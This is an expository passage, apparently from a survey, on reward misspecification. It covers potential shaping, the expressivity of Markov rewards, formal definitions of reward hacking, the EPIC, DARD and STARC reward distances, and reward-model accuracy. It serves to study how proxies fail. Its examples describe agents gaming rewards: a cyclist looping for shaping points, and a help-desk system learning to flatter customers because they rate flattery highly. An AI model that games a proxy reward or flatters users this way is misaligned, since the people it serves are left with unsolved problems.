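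An agent that receives a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns that the goal is worth anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and receives 100 for reaching the goal. If engineers add 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Riding back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, and a rider who does this for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result from an experiment in which the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles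 around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineers give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and there is no discounting, a step forward gains 3 extra points and a step back loses 3. A round trip then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone changed the reward.

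Adding up the extra rewards over a whole run shows why this works in general. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the second, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Individual steps around a loop can still carry a positive extra reward, but according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cancellation ensures that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

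Ng and colleagues wanted to keep the best policy the same, but potential shaping shifts the value of every policy equally and so preserves the whole order, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. With that knowledge, some other changes are harmless. If a step leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 2 in one case and 0 in the other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of change $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies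 the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

At the help desk, each conversation is a single step, so the ratings would rank behaviour the same way as the chance of a solved problem only if they equalled that chance times a positive number, plus a constant. Fitting those two numbers to the scripted and thorough replies gives a multiplier of 0.625 and a constant of 0.1875. The flattering reply would then need a rating of about 0.31 instead of 0.90.

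### Tasks that no reward expresses

The comparison so far assumes that the designers have a target reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start instead from what a designer wants and ask whether any reward expresses it. In their paper, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The orderings may be partial, so the designer can leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses an ordering if ranking the policies or trajectories by their returns reproduces it.

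Abel and colleagues use two standards for a set of acceptable policies. The stricter one requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest return. The looser one allows their returns to differ, as long as each is close to the best possible and higher than that of any unacceptable policy.

They prove that for each of the three forms, there are tasks that no *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. In an example with the same structure as one of theirs, a system writes a greeting and then a closing line, each in English or French. Either language is fine, but the message must not mix them. When the system writes the closing line, its state doesn't record which language it used for the greeting.

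A Markov reward then has to give separate scores to an English greeting, a French greeting, an English closing and a French closing. The returns of the two acceptable policies, English throughout and French throughout, add up to the sum of all four scores. The returns of the two unacceptable policies, which mix the languages, add up to the same sum. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both of the unacceptable ones, so no Markov reward can express the task, even by the looser standard.

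Suppose the company accepts every combination except French throughout. There is still no reward function that meets the stricter standard, because if both languages are optimal in the greeting and both are optimal in the closing, French throughout is optimal too. But a reward of 1 for each English part meets the looser standard. Ignoring discounting, the acceptable policies get returns of 2, 1 and 1, and French throughout gets 0.

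Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which the task is to choose any direction on a grid and keep moving that way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that no Markov reward can express this task because any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must also be optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

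One objection is that these tasks are inexpressible only because the state leaves out something relevant. If the state included the language of the greeting, a reward of 1 for a matching closing line would be enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes a similar objection and notes that a richer state resolves one of the counterexamples. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. The objection there is that it is odd for a designer to prefer one of two policies that behave identically. Both objections seem right, but the first is hard to act on, because engineers have to know which parts of the past matter before they write the reward.

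Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that constructs a reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the method calculates how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to look for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above those that differ from them by one action. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were arbitrary, the experiment does not show how often the tasks people want are inexpressible.

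The answer also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible with a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. An engineer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if they know exactly what the task is.

Tasks can also be specified with more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. The one-language task needs only two components. The first gives one point for a French greeting and one for an English closing, and the second gives one point for an English greeting and one for a French closing. A message in one language earns one point on each component, while a mixed message earns two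 on one and none on the other, so requiring at least one point on each separates them.

However, more expressive objectives can be harder to learn. Yang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-Learning Objectives*, studies objectives written in temporal logic. It proves that the usual guarantee of learning a nearly optimal policy with high probability is available only when a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to determine whether the objective is met.

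### Rewards that separate acceptable from unacceptable

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a definition of alignment on this account of tasks. They describe a task by a set of acceptable policies $\Pi_{acc}$ and a partial order in which every acceptable policy ranks at least as high as every unacceptable one. A reward $r$ is *task-aligned* if

$$J_r(\pi')<\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{acc}}J_r(\pi)\quad\text{for every unacceptable policy }\pi'.$$

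In other words, the worst acceptable policy still has a higher return than the best unacceptable one.

Suppose the help desk always sends the same kind of reply, and the company accepts any reply that solves at least 75% of problems. The careful and thorough replies are acceptable, with ratings of 0.70 and 0.75. The ratings are not task-aligned, because flattery is unacceptable but has a higher rating of 0.90. If customers gave flattery 0.65, the ratings would be task-aligned, even though flattery would still be rated above the scripted reply, which solves far more problems. The definition doesn't restrict the order among acceptable replies or among unacceptable ones.

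This tolerance suits a designer who only needs a good enough system. If the reward is task-aligned, any policy that maximises it is acceptable, and so is any policy whose return is at least that of the worst acceptable one. But to use that cutoff, the company would have to know that it is 0.70, which it can't work out from the ratings.

Zhou and Li apply the definition to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and the one that fits best may not be task-aligned. Their method therefore keeps the set of rewards under which the demonstrations come close to the highest achievable return, and trains a policy to have small regret even under the least favourable reward in that set. It alternates between training a second policy to find the highest return achievable under the current reward, improving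 the main policy, and searching the set for a reward that widens the gap between the two policies' returns.

They tested this in simulated mazes whose objects change position in every episode. With ten demonstrations, the method reached high returns after less training than the two standard methods it builds on. With one demonstration, it still did better than the one standard method they compared it with. It also did better when the demonstrations came from one kind of maze and the policy had to learn in others. They then added the method to an existing algorithm and tested it on four simulated-robot tasks, averaging the scores over four runs. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 92.9, on a task where the original algorithm's results varied widely between runs. On another task, the score stayed at 108.4.

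These results support the method more than the definition, because Zhou and Li measured how well the trained policies performed, not whether the inferred rewards separated acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Their guarantee also assumes that the candidate set contains a task-aligned reward, which nobody can check without already knowing which policies are acceptable.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, without assuming that training finds the best policy or follows any particular path. Two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

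$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a target reward function are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the average proxy reward $J_1$ while lowering the average target reward $J_2$.

An unhackable pair of rewards is uninteresting if one reward is *trivial*, meaning that every policy in the set has the same return, or if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank the policies identically. In all other unhackable pairs, at least one reward gives the same return to two policies that the other distinguishes. An engineer might hope for a proxy of this kind, which leaves out some details of the target but never reverses its ranking of two policies.

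Skalse and colleagues look for such proxies in an example where a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is really worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because any rise in the proxy adds at least 1 point from those two rooms, and the robot can lose at most 1 point by neglecting the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy score than cleaning only the other two rooms but is worth less.

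A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for every room, but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most. The proxy and the true reward are then unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because the attic and bedroom earn more proxy points than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5 together.

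In this example, each policy is a fixed list of rooms. If the robot can instead toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time has an average proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders.

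Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies are equivalent. The abstract leaves out the equivalent case, but the theorem includes it. Combined with the result on transformations, this means that the only non-trivial proxies that are safe over all policies are the target itself and versions of it that differ by shaping, redistribution and scaling.

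### Why mixtures break the match

The help desk example illustrates the theorem. Without the flattering reply, the ratings and the chance of a solved problem rank the remaining three replies in the same order, with thorough first, careful second and scripted last. The two measures are therefore equivalent if the system must always send the same kind of reply.

Now let the system choose at random. If it sends the careful reply with probability $p$, the thorough reply with probability $q$ and the scripted reply otherwise, then

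$$\text{target}=0.50+0.30p+0.40q,\qquad \text{proxy}=0.50+0.20p+0.25q.$$

Under the target, sending the thorough reply with probability 0.75 and the scripted reply otherwise is as good as always sending the careful reply, since $0.75\times0.40=0.30$. Under the ratings, the thorough reply needs a probability of 0.80, since $0.80\times0.25=0.20$. At any probability between 0.75 and 0.80, the target ranks the mixture above the careful reply and the ratings rank it below. For example, a mixture of 78% thorough and 22% scripted replies solves 81.2% of problems, while always sending the careful reply solves 80%. But the mixture has an average rating of 0.695, against 0.70 for the careful reply. If training moves the system from the mixture to the careful reply, the proxy rises and the target falls.

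The disagreement would vanish if the careful reply had a rating of 0.6875, because both exchange rates would then be 0.75. At any other value, the ratings and target scores would put some pair of mixtures in opposite orders. On a graph of $p$ against $q$, policies with equal target scores lie on parallel straight lines, and so do policies with equal ratings. If the two sets of lines have different slopes, some small change in $p$ and $q$ raises the target score but lowers the rating.

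In tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *visit counts*, the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts, just as the average rating is linear in $p$ and $q$. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, small changes to it can move the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows.

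The argument requires only a small region of policies in which the probabilities can vary freely. The theorem therefore still applies if we ignore policies that a competent learner would never choose, for example by considering only policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, with a small amount of random exploration.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a different proof of the theorem and extends it to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Here the reward is correct but the model's predictions are not. Some change of policy will improve the predicted return and lower the real one, unless the model and the real environment rank policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same return.

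### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if only finitely many policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward, there is then another that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward into its opposite. Along the way, every strict preference between policies has to pass through a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward that ties some policies the original ranked differently, but doesn't reverse the order of any.

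*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, the first tie is a tie between all the policies, so the new reward is trivial. The visit counts always lie on a line when there are only two policies. In that case, two non-trivial rewards can only agree or disagree about which policy is better, so they are either equivalent or hackable.

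For the three replies without flattery, a proxy that rates both careful and thorough at 0.70 would be one of those the theorem guarantees exist. It doesn't distinguish between the two but keeps both above the scripted reply. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is of this kind. Adding flattery, rated 0.90, makes the help desk's pair hackable even though there are only four fixed replies.

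There may also be few safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Of the 24 ways to order these policies, only 12 correspond to any reward. In each of those 12, a non-trivial reward can tie exactly two of the six pairs of policies without reversing the order of any other pair.

### Is the definition too strict?

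The mixture of thorough and scripted replies is a weak reason to reject the ratings. A system trained on them would end up giving the thorough reply, the best of the three, so nobody at the company would mind losing 1.2 percentage points in an unusual comparison. Yet the definition puts this case in the same category as constant flattery. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict".

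Skalse and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and defend it as a starting point for theory. They consider every pair of policies because training is unpredictable. It may stop at a policy that is far from optimal, or suddenly find a very different one with a much higher proxy score, so it is hard to justify leaving any policy out. They also stress that a hackable pair may never cause any trouble, although an unhackable pair guarantees that hacking will not occur.

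They think the main problem with the definition is that it is symmetric. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if some policy has a low proxy score and a very high target score, even if training on the proxy would never produce that policy. For example, a robot that is only learning to wash dishes might be able to solve climate change instead. That policy would score low on dishwashing and very high on human values, so the dishwashing reward counts as hackable relative to human values in general, but this is no reason to worry about using that reward to teach dishwashing. They do worry about *simple* policies with low proxy and high target scores, because a system may pass through these early in training and lead engineers to trust a proxy that later drives the target score down.

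This weakens one of Skalse and colleagues' own conclusions. They argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to broad human values, so rewards must either encode those values or risk hacking. The first part follows from the theorem if such values can be written as a reward, but it would follow even if every mismatch were as small as the one between the careful reply and the mixture. To conclude that a narrow reward is dangerous, we would also need some idea of how large the mismatches are and whether training is likely to reach them. Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions, and their practical advice, to test a trained policy before deploying it instead of relying on its reward, doesn't depend on the strict definition.

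One way to relax the definition is to consider fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers only two, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward. At the help desk, moving some probability from the scripted reply to the thorough one raises both scores, so the ratings are unhackable relative to the old policy and this new one, but they are hackable relative to the old policy and constant flattery. The two-policy definition matches what the company cares about, but the company can't tell which case applies until it knows which policy training will produce.

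Another approach weights disagreements by how likely they are to come up in training. Skalse and colleagues leave this to future work. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* takes a related approach, defining hacking for proxies that correlate with the target under a base policy.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest ignoring disagreements in which the target changes by less than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the policy uses only the three replies without flattery, no change that raises the average rating can lower the chance of a solved problem by more than 0.02. The worst case is a switch to the careful reply from a mixture with just under 80% thorough replies. With flattery included, the largest loss is 0.70, when the policy switches from always thorough to always flattering. With a tolerance of 0.05, the ratings would therefore pass in the first case and fail in the second. This difference is one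 of degree, so it calls for a distance between rewards instead of a yes-or-no test.

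## Can the distance between two reward functions be measured?

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why we can't measure the distance between two rewards by simply subtracting one from the other in every situation and averaging the size of the differences. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number can make the average difference huge without changing how the reward ranks policies. Multiplying the target reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with almost the same values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

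Engineers usually train a policy on the proxy and see how well it does on the target. This takes a lot of computation, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward, while a good result may not hold if the environment changes. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and looks perfectly aligned. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

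### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by putting each reward into a standard form that potential shaping cannot affect:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. To see why this works, suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $m$ be the average of the potential $\Phi$. The three terms in the expectation then change by $\gamma^2m-\gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s)-\gamma m$ and $\gamma m-\gamma^2m$. These changes sum to $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the added shaping.

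The next step is to compute both standardised rewards on transitions drawn from a *coverage distribution*, which is the distribution of situations over which we want to compare them, and to take the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between them. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

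A help-desk conversation is a single step, so standardising only subtracts an average from each column of the table. EPIC therefore depends only on the correlation between ratings and success rates.

| Coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Equal weight on all four replies | −0.29 | 0.80 |
| Equal weight, flattery excluded | 0.999 | 0.03 |

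The ratings look like a fairly good proxy on the conversations the system has now, and worse than a random proxy on the full range of replies it could learn to send. Both figures are correct, but the company needs the second because training on the ratings will change which replies are common.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, and the coverage distribution enters that theorem explicitly. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ is the best policy for $R_B$, then

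$$J_A(\pi_A)-J_A(\pi_B)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ must be large enough that neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. Constant flattery makes a reply with probability 0.01 certain, so $K$ is 100 under the reference policy, and the bound comes to more than 400 times the norm of the target reward. With equal weights $K$ drops to 4, the distance rises, and the bound is still about 51 times the norm. Neither figure is any use when the largest possible regret is 0.70.

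In practice the distance can be more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, trained policies on each one, and measured the average return under the true reward (closer to zero is better). They then repeated the training in a second maze with the wall moved. They also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does.

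| Reward | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
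| Adversarial imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC clearly separates the two that produce good policies from the two that don't, whichever coverage distribution is used. It gives little information about finer differences. In the second maze, the policy trained on preference comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward.

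Mirage has the smallest distance under expert coverage but leads to one of the worst policies. An expert heads straight for the goal and almost never goes near the tempting spot. A mixture of expert and random behaviour gets round the wall and then wanders, which is enough to reveal the problem.

### A small average error can hide a large regret

Mirage is an extreme case of a problem that can arise with any learned reward. Engineers fit a reward model to data and check that its average error on similar data is low. In the help desk example, the average error of 0.051 under the reference policy barely reflects flattery, but the optimised policy only flatters.

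One of two ways to rule this out is to make the average error much smaller than the probability of the rarest reply. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and every reply has a probability of at least $c$ in the data, the errors on any two replies add up to at most $\varepsilon/c$, so the regret of the policy that scores highest under the proxy is also at most $\varepsilon/c$. With $c=0.01$, the company would need an average error of 0.0005 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.05, which is about a hundredth of its current error. This condition can't realistically be met for a whole language model, which can write so many different answers that almost all of them have minuscule probabilities.

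The other way is to stop the trained policy from moving far from the data. If it never makes a reply more than $K$ times as likely as it was in the data, its average rating and its true success rate differ by at most $K\varepsilon$. With $K=2$, the policy with the highest ratings sends 20% scripted, 58% careful, 20% thorough and 2% flattering replies, and it solves 74.8% of problems, up from 62.4%. With $K=100$, the limit allows constant flattery, and maximizing the same proxy lowers the success rate to 20%.

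### Transitions that cannot happen

Broad coverage creates a problem when the reward is a neural network. EPIC's standard form combines random pairs of states, including pairs that no action could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward model was not trained on anything like this, so its output is arbitrary, and that output affects the distance.

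An alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the same formula but draws the next states from a model of the environment, either a simulator or a learned approximation. As a result, nearly all the transitions it uses could happen.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on an agent that has to dodge bouncing balls. One of their rewards was equivalent to the true reward on every possible transition and noise on impossible ones, so the noise could never affect a policy. An agent trained on this reward did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. When the coverage distribution came from random actions, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.64 and the DARD distance was 0.

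In a second task, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. Policies trained on a reward learned by regression had an average return of 82.3, against 32.8 for a reward learned from preferences. EPIC wrongly ranked the preference reward as closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, were too close to show how much the policies differed. Under expert coverage, DARD's distances were further apart, at 0.184 and 0.251.

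DARD's drawback is that it relies on the environment's dynamics staying roughly the same after deployment. Gleave and colleagues deliberately ignored the dynamics in EPIC so that the distance would still be meaningful if the dynamics changed. They describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best path when every step goes where the agent intends, and to different paths when the agent may slip into a "cliff" that carries a penalty. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards in either case. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD picks up noise in the reward model when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as happens when a robot moves in very small steps.

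### Bounding regret from both sides

Neither paper shows that a large distance has to mean trouble. Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a distance $d$ in a given environment. Let $J_1$ be the return under the target, and let $\Delta_1$ be the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get under it. The distance is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

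$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\Delta_1\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that some pair of policies, ranked that way by the proxy, has

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\ge\;L\,\Delta_1\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that following the proxy can't reduce the true reward by much. A large value of a complete distance guarantees that some change that increases the proxy reward would greatly reduce the true reward.

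EPIC is neither. Its upper bound is relative to the size of the reward, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, which can be very large even when the system has almost no influence on its return. Suppose the target gives 100 points on every sunny day, whatever the system does, and 1 point for a helpful reply. The proxy gives the same 100 points for sunshine, but 1 point for an unhelpful reply. Half of all days are sunny, at random, and $\gamma=0.9$. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is only 0.011 if the coverage is uniform, because the shared reward for sunshine dominates the correlation. The standard form can't remove this shared reward, since it contains no information about whether actions affect the next day's weather.

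Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that takes this into account. The standard form has to remove both potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, the two additive changes that leave the ranking of policies alone. One way is to pick any fixed policy, work out the value $V(s)$ of following it from each state, and replace the reward by

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big],$$

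where $S'$ is a state that the action can really lead to. In the weather example, this leaves only the part of the reward that depends on the reply. Each result is then divided by its overall size, and the distance between the two is taken with an ordinary norm.

Every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues argue that there is little room for a substantially better one. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance could give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because all policies are equally good in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC distances avoid this problem because they are defined for an environment fixed in advance.

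At the help desk, a STARC distance built on the Euclidean norm is 1.60 on a scale from 0 to 2, exactly twice the EPIC distance with equal weights. A version that weights replies by the reference policy is also a valid STARC distance, and it gives 0.55. Switching from always thorough to always flattering lowers the target reward by its full range, so $U$ has to be at least 0.62 for the first version and 1.8 for the second. The constant $U$ therefore depends on the choice of coverage, and a user who doesn't know $U$ can't turn a distance into a limit on regret.

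To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and calculated the regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Switching the norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norms mattered far more for EPIC's standard form, where one combination had a correlation of only 0.052.

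The distance is harder to measure in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. On the robot-arm task, the estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, so the real distance was 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but an engineer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the reward was equivalent to the true one.

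More recent evidence is less encouraging about using such distances to pick a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On fourteen simulated-robot tasks, it measures the EPIC distance from the best reward in each round to the benchmark's own reward. The generated rewards were much closer than random ones, at about 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.65 on one group of tasks. But the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on that group and +0.08 on the other. Revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards any closer to the benchmark's. One possible reason is that the coverage came only from competent policies, the choice that made Mirage look perfect. The benchmark's reward is also a doubtful standard. On one walking task, a scripted robot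 scored well by hopping while facing backwards.

### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

Developers of language models rarely calculate any of these distances. They usually measure a reward model's *accuracy*, the share of answer comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Training depends on more than the order of the scores, which is all that accuracy reflects.

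Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. Suppose customers rated scripted replies 0.890, careful ones 0.895, thorough ones 0.900 and flattering ones 0.20. These ratings have the same order and range as the target. But in the standard softmax setup, the initial push towards the thorough reply is about 19 times weaker than with the target, because the average rating, 0.886, is already close to the thorough reply's 0.900.

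They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model as a measurable "true" reward. A proxy that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together improved the true reward much more slowly than proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the model's own answers correctly. Across the reward models they compared, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, 0.83 with the variance of the scores, and 0.94 with accuracy and variance combined. The negative sign means little, because they compared only a handful of reward models and built one of them specifically to be accurate and low-variance. Early in training, some proxies improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

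How much accuracy matters depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, so only the ranking of the answers matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on its benchmark and performance on other tasks. It also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Very inaccurate ones gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

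Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy was a weak predictor of the trained policy's performance, but a score that also takes the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 with that performance on one data set. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may well pick wrong ones once training changes the answers it has to judge.

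Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that should do no harm, such as mistakes in comparing answers that all score below the language model's current average. The adjustment usually strengthened the correlation between accuracy and improvement in the true reward, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that EPIC, DARD and STARC, like accuracy, don't account for how training moves from one policy to the next. An error can even speed up training. A language model may get stuck on a common, mediocre answer that earns a decent reward, and a reward model that underrates that answer pushes the language model towards a rarer and better one.

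They also prove that errors on improbable answers have little effect for a limited time. Suppose the help desk's ratings were correct except that flattery was rated 1.00 instead of 0.20. The theorem guarantees that training on these ratings gives nearly the same policy as training on the target, within 0.10 in total variation distance, but only until the share of scripted replies has fallen from 60% to about 59%. The policies surely stay close for longer than the theorem guarantees, but with enough training the system would still end up flattering every customer.

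## What happens to the goal when the proxy is optimised harder?

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is usually a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. A smaller $\beta$ lets the new policy move further from the reference policy, so training can optimise the proxy harder.

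In a one-step problem such as the help desk, the best policy under this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\text{reference probability}\times e^{\text{proxy}/\beta}.$$

The flattering reply's rating is 0.40 higher than the scripted reply's. With $\beta=0.1$, its probability relative to the scripted reply's therefore grows by a factor of $e^4\approx55$, and its share of conversations rises from 1% to 12%.

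| $\beta$ | Share of flattering replies | Average rating | Chance the problem is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
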